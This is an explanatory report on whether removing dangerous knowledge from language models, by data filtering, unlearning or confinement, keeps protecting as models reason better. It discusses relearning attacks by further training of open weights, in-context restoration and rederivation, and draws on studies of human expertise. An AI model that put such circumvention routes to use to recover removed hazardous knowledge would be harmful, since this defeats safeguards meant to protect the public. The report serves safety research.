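# Whether removing knowledge protects less as AI models reason better

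## How knowledge is removed from a model, and what counts as protection

A language model is a computer program that predicts how text continues. It learns to do this in pretraining, a long first stage of training on web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code, and it also absorbs much of what those texts contain. Some of that knowledge could be used to cause harm. For example, the knowledge needed to make a vaccine overlaps with the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. Developers have therefore tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of their models or to remove it afterwards. This report calls all these methods *knowledge removal*. They are attractive because nobody can trick a model into revealing information it does not contain.

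A common forecast is that this attraction will fade, because a model that reasons, reads and searches well enough can work out or look up whatever its developers left out. Whether that is right depends a good deal on the meanings of "removed", "protection" and "stronger" model, and people who disagree about the forecast often define all three differently.

### How a model comes to know something

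Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure measures how poor the prediction was, which is called the loss, and slightly adjusts the model's weights to reduce it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes weights as the strengths of the connections between the nodes of a neural network. A large model has billions of weights but no list of facts that an engineer could open and edit.

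To study how models learn individual facts, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, resumed pretraining on partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model. They added short passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars, that the model could not have seen before. Each encounter with a passage raised the probability of the right words almost at once, but the gain faded as training continued on other text, until the next encounter raised the probability again. The gain was largest for the exact wording, smaller for paraphrases, and smallest for statements that combined several sentences of the passage. A model therefore learns a fact through many small gains that outpace forgetting, which is why it tends to retain facts about subjects that the training text mentions often, but mostly not about rare ones.

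### Three families of removal

The most direct method is pretraining data filtering, which leaves documents or tokens on a chosen subject out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built such a filter for text related to biological weapons. They used a language model to extract key terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject. Any training document with two or more of those terms went to a small classifier, trained on expert-labelled examples, which decided whether to keep it. Fewer than 10% of documents reached the classifier, and it used less than 1% as much computation as training the model. In a stricter version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the key terms flagged, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

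Filtering whole documents is coarse, since an otherwise harmless page may contain one dangerous paragraph. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens in two ways. The first lets the model read the unwanted tokens as context but does not train it to predict them. This keeps the text coherent, but the model may still learn something about the subject. The second hides the tokens behind a placeholder, which removes more information but leaves gaps in the surrounding text.

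Unlearning changes a finished model so that it no longer shows certain knowledge. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) surveys the techniques. Gradient ascent runs training in reverse on the unwanted text, raising the model's loss on it, and tends to damage unrelated abilities too. Representation misdirection trains the model so that its internal activity on dangerous text moves towards random noise. Other methods teach the model to answer "I don't know". Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said it tried filtering harmful content out of the training data because erasing it afterwards without impairing other abilities is difficult.

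Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, object that most of these methods should not be called unlearning. In the strict sense, they argue, unlearning makes a model indistinguishable, or nearly so, from one trained from scratch on the training set *D* without *F*, the part to be forgotten. A model that merely refuses questions about *F*, or answers them with noise, fails that test however badly it scores on them. This report uses the term more loosely because most of the literature does, but the objection has merit. A request to forget can also be vague. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France should also avoid saying that the Eiffel Tower stands in the capital.

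The third family lets the model learn the dangerous subject, but in a part of the network that developers can later delete. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of controlling which weights each piece of training text can change. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) uses a variant in which text labelled as dangerous updates only a small reserved portion of the network. The researchers switch that portion off while the model trains on text labelled as safe, so that the rest of the network learns to work without it, and they set the reserved weights to zero at the end. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) instead adds a small module for each sensitive subject alongside the shared network. Virology text always updates the virology module and, in the main experiment, updates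 the shared weights only half the time.

Confinement takes more engineering than filtering, but it has two advantages. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that one training run yields both a model with the capability, which a developer might offer only to trusted users, and a model without it. Confinement is also less sensitive to labeling errors. When a filter misses a document, the model learns it, whereas under confinement much of what the missed document teaches still ends up in the part of the model that can be deleted.

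### Compared with what?

Experiments on all three families divide subjects into a *forget domain*, which should be removed, and a *retain domain*, which should stay intact. Rathi and Radford used medicine as the forget domain, a harmless stand-in for something dangerous, and wanted to keep related subjects such as biology. The more closely related the two domains are, the harder it is to remove one without the other, because they overlap. This overlap is called *entanglement*.

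Most of these experiments also need an *unfiltered twin*, a model trained in the same way but with nothing removed. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models and the unfiltered one the same design and the same number of training tokens, 550 billion, so that any difference would come from what the text contained. Comparing a model with its twin shows how much the removal changed. Testing whether the knowledge is gone or only hidden requires a different comparison, with the reference model that Yoon and colleagues insist on, which never saw the forget set.

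With those terms in place, "how well does removal protect?" turns out to be at least three questions.

One way to judge protection is by what the altered model can still do in absolute terms. A common measure is WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge that serves as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Each question has four answer choices, so guessing earns about 25%. Absolute performance matters most to someone worried about an attack, because an attacker gets whatever help the model gives, regardless of how much better the unaltered model would have been.

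Another is how far the altered model falls behind its twin. Raw differences in loss are hard to interpret, because each further reduction costs more training than the last, so researchers convert them into computation. Rathi and Radford report a *compute slowdown*: how many times more training compute a filtered model needs to match an unfiltered model's loss on the forget domain. Roland and colleagues use a *compute ratio*. They fit a curve to the twin's training run that gives its loss at every step, and then read the curve backwards:

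$$\text{compute ratio} = \frac{\text{step at which the twin had the altered model's final loss}}{\text{step at which the twin had its own final loss}}$$

A ratio of 0.1 means that the altered model predicts text on the subject as well as the twin did a tenth of the way through training. A lower ratio means stronger removal. A slowdown of 10 is roughly equivalent to a ratio of 0.1, though the two groups derive their curves differently. Both figures are based on loss, which measures how well a model predicts text about a subject. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that loss may not fully show what the model can do with its knowledge of the subject.

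The remaining measure is how hard it is to restore the knowledge. Shilov and colleagues count how many tokens of forget-domain text a model must train on to match the unaltered model's loss. Roland and colleagues allow the attacker about half a million tokens and measure how much knowledge returns. This difficulty matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. It can also be smaller than it sounds. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note that thousands of steps of further training may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. They add that it is unclear whether finding the right text to train on is a serious obstacle.

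These measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model becomes useful to an attacker once it can answer 45 of 100 questions correctly on a test of the forget domain. In this hypothetical case, a small model scores 40 unfiltered and 30 filtered, while a much larger one scores 85 unfiltered and 50 filtered. The gap grows from 10 points to 35, so filtering is more effective in the larger model. But the larger model is still above the 45-point threshold after filtering, while the small model was below it even without filtering.

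The same thing can happen with loss. Suppose the twin's loss falls with training compute $C$ as $C^{-a}$ and the filtered model's as $C^{-b}$, where $0 < b < a$. The twin then needs only $C^{b/a}$ compute to match the filtered model, so the slowdown is $C^{1-b/a}$. As $C$ grows, the slowdown rises even though the filtered model's loss keeps falling and it knows more. Rathi and Radford interpret their results as a smaller exponent on the forget domain.

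### What "stronger" can mean

A model may be stronger because it has more parameters (weights) and was trained on more data. It may be stronger because it belongs to a newer generation, which usually means the developer changed the data, design and training recipe together. It may be a *reasoning model*, trained to write out long intermediate reasoning before it answers. A model may also get more time to think about each answer, with its weights unchanged, or have access to tools such as a search engine or a program that runs code.

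More parameters, access to a search engine and longer thinking may not affect removal in the same way. A larger model might learn a subject from the few documents a filter missed, and Casper and colleagues say it is an open question whether larger models need more extensive filtering for this reason. A search engine adds nothing to the weights, but it could make the filtering irrelevant by finding what was left out. Longer thinking helps only if the pieces of an answer are already available to the model.

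Most scaling experiments vary only size and data. Rathi and Radford trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and Roland and colleagues from 50 million to 5 billion. Neither series includes reasoning models, and Roland and colleagues say they do not know how later training stages would affect the separation their method creates. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains in frontier models since January 2025 have come increasingly from training after pretraining and from extra computation when models are used, rather than from size alone. The experiments therefore best control for size and data, which get the least attention in the forecast.

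### Four ways to fill a gap

*Residual knowledge* is knowledge that has been suppressed but not erased from the weights. It is mainly a problem for unlearning. Yoon and colleagues cite cases in which a paraphrase, a question in another language, or even quantization (storing the weights at lower precision to save memory) brought back supposedly forgotten material. A well-filtered model has little such knowledge to recover beyond what the filter missed.

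*Relearning* restores the removed knowledge by training the model further on related text. It requires that text and either the model's weights or a service that lets customers train the model.

Removed knowledge can be restored without access to the model's weights or any further training. Through *in-context learning*, a model can use information that someone puts in the prompt or that it finds by searching. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that even perfect removal therefore fails to control what a model does. In their toy example, a model has learned that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and its developer then deletes the concept of a tiger completely. The model keeps "cat", "big" and "striped" because it needs them for house cats and zebras, so a user can restore the concept by defining a tiger in the prompt.

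In *rederivation*, the model works out the missing knowledge from what it still knows. Barez and colleagues warn that a model might rebuild a deleted chemical synthesis by recombining harmless chemistry. In the tiger example, the user supplies the definition and the model only applies it, so it is not quite rederivation, though discussions of the forecast tend to conflate the two. The difference matters in practice because a developer can hope to screen prompts and search results for dangerous text, but there may be no such text to catch when the model does the whole derivation itself.

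### The forecast as a claim

O'Brien (2026), one of two lead authors on *Deep Ignorance*, wrote on the forum LessWrong in autumn 2026 that aggressive filtering may work for a time but "won't hold up as model capabilities improve", because a model can relearn the removed knowledge or be given it in text. A reader of his earlier announcement of the filtering results had argued that a model could also rederive dangerous knowledge. The abilities it would use to do this, the reader said, are the same ones that make it useful elsewhere, so a developer can't remove them and keep the model useful.

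Testing the forecast requires applying one removal method, equally thoroughly, to the same forget domain in a series of models that reason, read and use tools increasingly well. Let $A(s)$ be the altered model's success on tasks that require the removed knowledge, at strength $s$, and let $U(s)$ be the success, under the same conditions, of an otherwise identical model with nothing removed. The strong form of the forecast is that the gap $U(s) - A(s)$ shrinks as $s$ grows, even though nobody trains the altered model on the missing material. Relearning needs a separate claim because an outsider restores the knowledge. That claim is that bringing $A$ up to $U$ takes less training as $s$ grows.

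There is also a weak form of the claim, which is only that $A(s)$ will eventually pass whatever level counts as dangerous. That can come true even while removal grows more effective by every relative measure, as in the invented test above, and it requires little more than continued progress in AI. The strong form is the contested one. If the gap widens across models of different size, that is evidence against the strong form only in that sense of "stronger". A narrowing gap isn't conclusive either if the twin is already close to a perfect score, because then only the altered model has room to improve.

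## Which missing knowledge reasoning can rebuild

The strong form of the forecast holds only if the altered model can rebuild the knowledge its developers removed. That depends on both how well the model reasons and what is missing. It can work out some facts from others it still has. It can learn other facts only by observing the world. Still others can't be deduced from anything, so better reasoning doesn't help recover them at all.

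### Three kinds of missing knowledge

*Derivable* knowledge follows from what the model retains. Theorems follow from axioms, and a programmer who has forgotten a standard sorting routine can usually write another. Everyday facts can be derivable too. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) treats a fact as a relation between two objects and uses rules to deduce new facts from old ones. For example, if Z is X's husband and Y's father, then Y is X's child under one rule, which ignores stepchildren. Deleting "Y is X's child" achieves little while the model still holds the other two facts. A developer would also have to break every chain of reasoning that leads to the deleted fact. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes this as working backwards from effect to cause. It may mean removing premises that the developer wanted to keep.

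Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, calls everything that must be removed the *forget-closure*: the target result, its paraphrases, the intermediate results that lead to it and any indirect route. In mathematics, no developer can remove all of this, because a theorem follows from axioms that a useful model must keep, so removal can only make the derivation longer.

*Empirical* knowledge requires observation or experiment. Examples include the melting point of a new alloy, the dose at which a drug becomes toxic, and the practical skills that laboratory workers learn by repeating a procedure and making mistakes. The line between empirical and derivable knowledge isn't sharp, since a good enough theory lets a model calculate some constants that chemists used to measure. But when theory allows several values, someone still has to measure the actual one.

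Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, had a language model write scripts to generate readings from a short circuit containing diodes, and compared the output with real readings. The generated readings were consistent with one another to within rounding error, whereas the real ones scattered by about 0.006 ohms. When the researchers gave the model the full experimental procedure, it placed every voltage below the range in which the diodes take effect. They conclude that language models cannot extrapolate beyond their training data, but one circuit is far too little evidence for that, and a physicist who had to produce readings without using the apparatus might not do much better.

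*Arbitrary* knowledge does not follow from any rule. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the year *The Shining* was published. A cleaner example is a serial number chosen by 40 coin flips, which has $2^{40}$ possible values, about 1.1 trillion. If nothing the model has read depends on how the coins fell, every value remains equally likely however long the model thinks, because thinking can only use information it already has. Any model's guess then has a $2^{-40}$ chance of being right.

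Most facts are less arbitrary than that. If what the model retains narrows the answer to $2^b$ equally likely possibilities, a guess succeeds with probability $2^{-b}$. A model that knows only that *The Shining* appeared in the last third of the twentieth century is choosing among about 33 years, or 5 bits. The odds improve if the model can test its guesses. If a lock accepts a million guesses a second, trying every 40-bit code takes less than 13 days, although the missing information then comes from the lock. The names and catalogue numbers that no model can deduce are often the easiest things to look up, so removing them may protect well against reasoning but do little when a search engine is available.

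### When several steps are missing

A harmful task usually requires more than one piece of missing knowledge. Suppose it requires ten, and the model gets one try at rebuilding each, with an independent probability $q$ of success. The model then completes the task with probability $q^{10}$.

| Chance of rebuilding each step ($q$) | Chance of rebuilding all ten ($q^{10}$) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
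| 0.7 | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 35% |
| 0.97 | 74% |

As $q$ rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the task completion rate barely changes, so someone who measures only completed tasks could reasonably conclude that the filter is working. Testing single steps would reveal the improvement earlier. The much smaller increase from 0.9 to 0.97 then doubles the success rate. If the unfiltered twin always completes the task, the gap between the two models falls from 99.9 to 26 percentage points over the range of the table, with most of the fall near the end.

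Removing more knowledge lengthens the chain, but this adds limited protection because the $q$ a model needs rises slowly. For an even chance of rebuilding all the missing steps, a model needs a $q$ of about 0.93 for ten steps and about 0.97 for twenty.

The calculation is unrealistic in several ways, and the resulting errors don't all go in the same direction. Real steps vary in difficulty. If a model rebuilds nine steps 99% of the time each and the tenth only 1% of the time, it completes the task 0.9% of the time, whereas ten steps at its average rate of 89% would give 32%. A single step that requires a measurement can therefore preserve the protection long after the model can reliably rebuild the others.

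The steps are not independent either. If all ten depend on the same idea, a model gets either all of them or none, depending on whether it has the idea. At $q = 0.5$ it could then succeed half the time instead of once in a thousand, and its success rate would rise in proportion to $q$. The abrupt failure in the table requires many independent steps of similar difficulty.

The assumption of a single try matters most, because a model that can test its work need not get each step right first time.

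### Why cheap checking matters

If the model with $q = 0.5$ can test each step before moving on, it needs two tries per step on average, or about 20 in all. Even with a limit of five tries per step, it completes the chain 73% of the time. If it can test only the finished result, it needs about 1,024 complete attempts on average. If it can test nothing, extra attempts don't help, because it can't recognise the right answer.

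Computer programs are easy to test by running them. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) used this in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* to test directly whether models can rederive missing knowledge. They took three open-weight models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and used unlearning to suppress 20 classic algorithms, one at a time. They then gave the models programming problems that called for the missing algorithm, with time limits meant to rule out slower methods. The models could run code and revise failed answers, and a copy of the same model commented on what had gone wrong.

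Without hints, 11 of the 20 algorithms were recovered by at least one model. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning model recovered Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm in 56% of trials, and the 12-billion-parameter one did so in 88%. No model recovered the other nine, which included Strassen's matrix multiplication algorithm and all six algorithms that a programming site rated hardest. The smaller reasoning model recovered ten algorithms, while a non-reasoning model of the same size from the same family recovered six. That fits the forecast, although the non-reasoning model was also worse at programming before any unlearning.

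Feedback helped less than the arithmetic above would suggest. It raised the small reasoning model's average success rate from 20.5% to 30.1%, and to 36.6% when a stronger model wrote the comments, but the number of algorithms recovered stayed at ten. Retries multiply a model's chances only if the attempts are independent, and a model that lacks the central idea tends to keep failing for the same reason.

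Both the successes and the failures are hard to interpret. Unlearning was incomplete, and between 18% and 28% of test questions about Dijkstra's algorithm still elicited some knowledge of it, so its recovery may be partly due to residual knowledge. Zhao and colleagues also found that preventing reasoning models from writing an algorithm's name, without any unlearning, cut their success rate by 23 percentage points on average. Much of what looks like reasoning in these problems is apparently recall. The failures are hard to interpret because unlearning sometimes did wider damage. The largest model's score on a mathematics competition test fell from 82% to 46% after it unlearned one of the algorithms it never recovered. Still, with step-by-step hints, both reasoning models solved at least one problem for every algorithm, so they could generally write the program once they had the idea.

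Far stronger models have now produced mathematics that no text contained. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He steered the early approach, and the model outpaced him towards the end. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later, after volunteers confirmed that it proves exactly the statement already in Lean's standard library and several independently written checkers accepted it. Separate checks reported in Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) found that it assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

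The user does not have to be an expert. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI* describes a 23-year-old with no advanced training who got a proof from ChatGPT that used a method no human had thought of. Models can also produce results in hours rather than months. Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers in October 2026 and that its models spent an average of three hours on each.

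Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but a person still has to read what it proves. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because it accidentally allows zero. Of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem.

An earlier attempt on the Riemann hypothesis shows how many failed ideas a model can work through when checking them takes little effort. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. It then coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half. Two of them developed the key ideas, 30 tried to find new ones and failed, and 13 checked arguments. Together they ran thousands of numerical tests. They raised the proportion of the relevant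 zeros known to satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%, but did not prove the hypothesis.

That result combined several published lines of research, and nobody had removed any number theory from the model. The 2026 proofs therefore show that a model can derive something new from a large body of published mathematics. They are weaker evidence about whether it could rebuild a subject after also losing the intermediate results.

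Laboratory subjects are also harder because each attempt can take much longer. Done one after another, 1,024 attempts take 17 minutes at one second each but almost 20 years at one week each. A failed experiment is also ambiguous, because the idea may be wrong, the sample contaminated or the technique clumsy. Yang recommends starting rederivation tests with proofs and programs, which can be checked automatically, before moving on to physics, chemistry or biology. Computer security is closer to mathematics, since an attacker with a copy of the target can quickly test whether a program breaks into it. If the forecast is right, it should come true for hacking well before biology.

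### The argument from human discovery

People who doubt the value of removal often make a more general case: humans discovered this knowledge once, so a capable enough model can discover it again. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. People once lacked the knowledge and worked it out.
2. The filtered model has everything they worked from.
3. It reasons at least as well as they did.
4. It can therefore work the knowledge out too.

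People worked out the scientific knowledge that developers want to remove, but names and serial numbers can't be worked out because somebody assigned them. It is no longer outlandish to assume that a model can reason as well as the discoverers, at least in mathematics. But such a model would still lack some of what they worked from. The discoverers could do another experiment when reasoning got them no further. They had years to work, colleagues who caught their mistakes and institutions that paid for the failures. They also relied, as human experts still do, on a great deal of stored knowledge.

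A filtered model starts with later science and better theories than the original discoverers had, and it may know that what they discovered is possible, which spares it many dead ends. Copies of a model can also work in parallel and criticise one another, as Claude's did, which makes up for some of the time and colleagues the discoverers had. But the copies cannot replace the experiments unless the results survive somewhere in the retained text. If a filter removes every statement of a conclusion but leaves the measurements that supported it, the model could be in a better position than the people who first drew that conclusion. If the filter removes the measurements too, the model lacks evidence those people had. Vintage models, which are trained only on text from before a historical date, offer one way to test how much a model can work out from the surviving evidence.

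Even where a model can work out the missing knowledge, it might be able to answer on request, or it might need a two-year project with a laboratory. If it needs the project, removing the knowledge still protects against everyone who doesn't have a laboratory.

### Discovery and the statistics of training data

In November 2026 Uzunoglu and colleagues proposed a mathematical link between what a model can discover and how often facts appear in its training data. They start from *monofacts*, facts that appear exactly once. The monofact rate $\hat\mu$ is the number of monofacts divided by the number of training documents. A high rate suggests that many true statements are missing from the data, just as a birdwatcher who has seen most species on their list only once should expect to have missed many others.

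Kalai and Vempala had already used this idea in 2024 to explain why models state falsehoods. In their theory every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, which leaves almost no room for discovery. Uzunoglu and colleagues add a *frontier* of plausible candidates, each of which has a probability between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ of being true given the training data. Let $\rho$ be the share of the model's unseen statements that fall outside the frontier, and $D$ the expected probability that it produces a true statement from inside. Leaving out calibration error and some small correction terms,

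$$\alpha(1-\rho)\,\hat\mu \;\le\; D \;\le\; \beta\,\hat\mu$$

For example, if $\hat\mu = 0.2$, $\alpha = 0.1$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.5$, between 1% and 10% of the model's statements would be discoveries.

The theory makes strong assumptions, namely that each document contains one statement, that the training data contains no falsehoods, and that false statements vastly outnumber true ones. Calibration error is small only if the model's probabilities match how often statements occur. Uzunoglu and colleagues concede that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are difficult to estimate in practice. The theory also does not account for the effort of reasoning, because any statement that the training data settles counts as obvious, however long the proof. It therefore applies to empirical guesses but barely to theorems.

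To test it, the researchers trained two open-weight models on materials data with different proportions of monofacts, meaning here combinations of chemical elements that appear only once. They then asked the models for materials that were added to a public database only later. They ran a parallel test with edits to DNA sequences. In both tests, models trained on more monofacts made more discoveries. More reasoning effort led to more discoveries, but models trained on fewer monofacts did worse at every level of effort. Models trained only on the DNA task did much worse at finding materials, and the proportion of monofacts in their training made no difference to how many they found.

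This suggests that reasoning does not make up for missing exposure to a subject, but the evidence is indirect for knowledge removal because both models had ordinary pretraining, with nothing filtered out. The model trained on DNA also had no practice at the materials task.

The bounds apply to what a model proposes, before anyone checks it. If each proposal has a 1% chance of being a discovery and checking is easy, a model can make a thousand proposals and keep the good ones. False proposals matter much more when checking is hard. Under the theory, a model whose frontier candidates are each 50% likely to be true produces one falsehood for every discovery, and in a laboratory each falsehood takes an experiment to rule out.

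## What human experts owe to stored knowledge and to reasoning

People who expect a strong reasoner to fill gaps in its own knowledge are making an assumption about how much of expertise is reasoning. Psychologists have studied that question in humans since the 1940s, using chess players, physicists, musicians and soldiers.

In 1943 Raymond Cattell divided intelligence into two parts, and his former student John Horn later developed the distinction. *Fluid reasoning* is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. *Crystallized knowledge* is what a person has learned from experience and schooling. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* defines it to include specialised knowledge of a field as well as vocabulary and general knowledge. *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) describes the usual tests. To test fluid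 reasoning, psychologists might have a person work out the next item in a pattern of shapes. To test crystallized knowledge, they ask about the meanings of words or general information. Many real tasks need both, and people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on the other.

Knowledge and reasoning change differently with age. *Processing speed moderates the relationship between age and crystallized intelligence* (2026) reports that people's mental speed declines steadily from early adulthood and their reasoning declines at an accelerating rate, but their vocabulary keeps growing until their 60s. In an early study described in *Cognition in Healthy Aging*, Jones and Conrad gave US Army tests from the First World War to 1,191 people aged 10 to 60. Scores differed only slightly with age on general information, and more on number series and verbal analogies. In comparisons like this,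 the effects of schooling can look like effects of ageing, because older people had usually had less schooling. According to *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition* (2024), Cattell thought that fluid reasoning sets the peak of performance in childhood and crystallized knowledge sets it in adult life.

### What experts have stored

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud as they chose a move. Masters considered better moves than weaker players did, but not more of them. De Groot judged that Max Euwe, a world champion, understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes. We can't tell from this comparison whether Euwe's advantage came from knowledge or talent.

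In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) gave a master, a strong club player and a beginner five seconds to look at positions from the middle of real games, with 24 to 26 pieces on the board. The players then had to rebuild each position from memory. On the first try, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon shuffled the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had with real positions.

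A better general memory would have helped the master with random boards as well as real positions. Chase and Simon concluded that the master recognised familiar groups of four or five pieces and could hold about five groups in mind, roughly as many as anyone else. The usual estimate is that a master has stored about 50,000 such patterns. The study tested only three players, and later experiments found that strong players keep a small advantage even on random boards, perhaps because some familiar patterns turn up by chance. That advantage is much smaller than with real positions, so the main conclusion still holds.

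Besides facts, physicists also store categories of problems, grouped by the law that solves them. Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, gave 24 textbook problems to eight advanced doctoral students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. They asked the students to sort the problems by how they would solve them, without working them out. Both groups made between eight and nine piles on average, but the undergraduates grouped problems about the same objects, such as blocks on inclined planes, while the doctoral students grouped problems that the same law would solve, such as the conservation of energy.

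In a second study, Chi and colleagues wrote problems in which the objects and the laws varied separately. One pair was identical except for the question at the end. A novice sorted the problems entirely by objects, while a physics professor sorted all but one of the 20 by the law the researchers intended. The undergraduates in the first study had just taken a course on these laws, so they mostly lacked knowledge of when to use each one. Someone can therefore know the facts of a field and still be unable to do much with them.

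Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer report in *Differentiating expert and novice cognitive structures* that attempts to repeat this famous experiment frequently fail, because the choice of problems strongly affects whether experts and novices sort them differently. Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre found in *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices* that experts did rely mainly on the underlying physics, but that superficial similarities between problems still hurt their performance.

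### The dispute over practice

It takes years to store this much knowledge. In 1993, Anders Ericsson and colleagues asked violinists at a Berlin music academy to estimate how long they had spent on deliberate practice, meaning activities designed to improve their playing. By age 20, the best violinists had accumulated more than 10,000 hours on average, about 2,500 more than the good ones and 5,000 more than the least accomplished group. Ericsson and colleagues concluded that differences in practice largely account for differences in expert performance, and that innate talent has almost no direct role apart from height and body size.

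Hambrick, Macnamara and colleagues (2016) dispute this in *Beyond Born versus Made*. They reanalyzed six studies of chess and eight of music, and found that practice explained 34% of the variation in chess skill and 30% in musical skill, after correction for measurement error. Practice left most of the variation unexplained, but the rest isn't necessarily due to talent, because some people start younger or have better teachers. Ericsson objected that the analysis ignored forgetting and injuries.

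Both sides treat practice as important, and neither set of figures measures what a gifted person could do without it, because the people in these studies had practised, many of them for years. If everyone in a sample has already learned the basics, the basics explain none of the differences in their performance, even though nobody could perform without learning them.

### How much general ability adds

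Burgoyne and colleagues combined 19 studies with 1,779 participants to see whether cleverer people play better chess. The correlation between fluid reasoning and chess skill was 0.24, so fluid reasoning explained about 6% of the variation in skill (0.24 squared).

Reasoning seems to matter more at the start. Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald (2019), in *Domain-General Models of Expertise*, give corrected correlations between reasoning and chess skill of 0.33 for unranked players and 0.10 for ranked ones. But nearly all the ranked players were adults and nearly all the unranked ones were young, and skill was measured differently in the two groups. Ranked players also differ less from one another in skill, which by itself weakens any correlation. Reasoning may well become less important as players improve, but these figures can't separate that from the effects of age and measurement.

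Studies of job performance have much larger samples. Hambrick and colleagues reanalysed records of 10,088 US military personnel in 31 jobs to compare aptitude test scores with performance on hands-on tasks. The correlation was 0.34 in the first year of service and 0.21 in the second, then stayed at about 0.2. In an earlier analysis of the same project, the least able group still performed worse after more than three years than the most able group did at the start. Among civilians with over ten years in a job, general ability still correlated at 0.20 with supervisors' ratings.

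These studies do not isolate fluid reasoning, however. The military test covers arithmetic reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading comprehension and vocabulary. A soldier with a high score may reason well, but may also have learned more at school.

Science is closer to the kind of work that developers worry about. Hambrick and colleagues cite a large analysis of the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate study. After statistical correction, scores on the general test correlated at 0.10 with later research productivity, and scores on the test of the student's own subject correlated at 0.21. For citations, the correlations were closer, at 0.20 and 0.24. Extreme ability also helps. Among children who scored in the top 1% on a university admissions test by the age of 13, those at the 99.9th percentile were about five times as likely as those at the 99.1st to publish later in a scientific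 or technical journal. They had also had many years to learn a field, so the result is weak evidence of what they could have done without learning one.

### Whether reasoning replaces knowledge, multiplies it or speeds it up

Because both knowledge and ability matter, the forecast depends on how they combine. Suppose reasoning $R$ and knowledge $K$ each run from 0 to 1. The table gives the performance gap between a person who knows most of a field ($K = 0.9$) and one who knows little of it ($K = 0.1$) under three simple rules for combining $R$ and $K$.

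| How reasoning and knowledge combine | Performance | Gap when $R = 0.5$ | Gap when $R = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each can replace the other | $R + K - RK$ | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| They add | $(R + K)/2$ | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| They multiply | $RK$ | 0.40 | 0.72 |

The three rules give the same gap for average reasoners, so a study of such people could not show which rule is correct. But a very clever person who knows little would score 0.91 if reasoning replaces knowledge, 0.50 if the two add, and 0.09 if they multiply. The strong form of the forecast, in which the gap shrinks, requires something like the first rule.

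Psychologists have tested all three, usually with *working memory capacity*, which is how much a person can keep in mind while doing something else with it. This differs from fluid reasoning, but people who score well on one tend to score well on the other. *Understanding How Working Memory Capacity and Domain-Specific Knowledge Influence Memory Performance* (Hahn and Kellogg, 2018) describes a 2002 study by Hambrick and Engle in which people tried to remember the events in fictional radio broadcasts of baseball games. People with a larger working memory remembered more, and the advantage was largest among those who already knew a lot about baseball. The multiplication rule predicts this pattern, which psychologists call "rich-get-richer".

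Hahn and Kellogg did not find it in a similar study with video. Seventy students watched two half-innings of real baseball and described each one from memory. During one description, they also had to remember six-digit numbers. Baseball knowledge and working memory both helped, but their effects added up. The extra task made recall worse by a similar amount whether or not a student knew the game. *The role of working memory capacity in soccer tactical decision making* (2023) similarly reports that working memory helped players at every level of expertise choose what to do next in a match.

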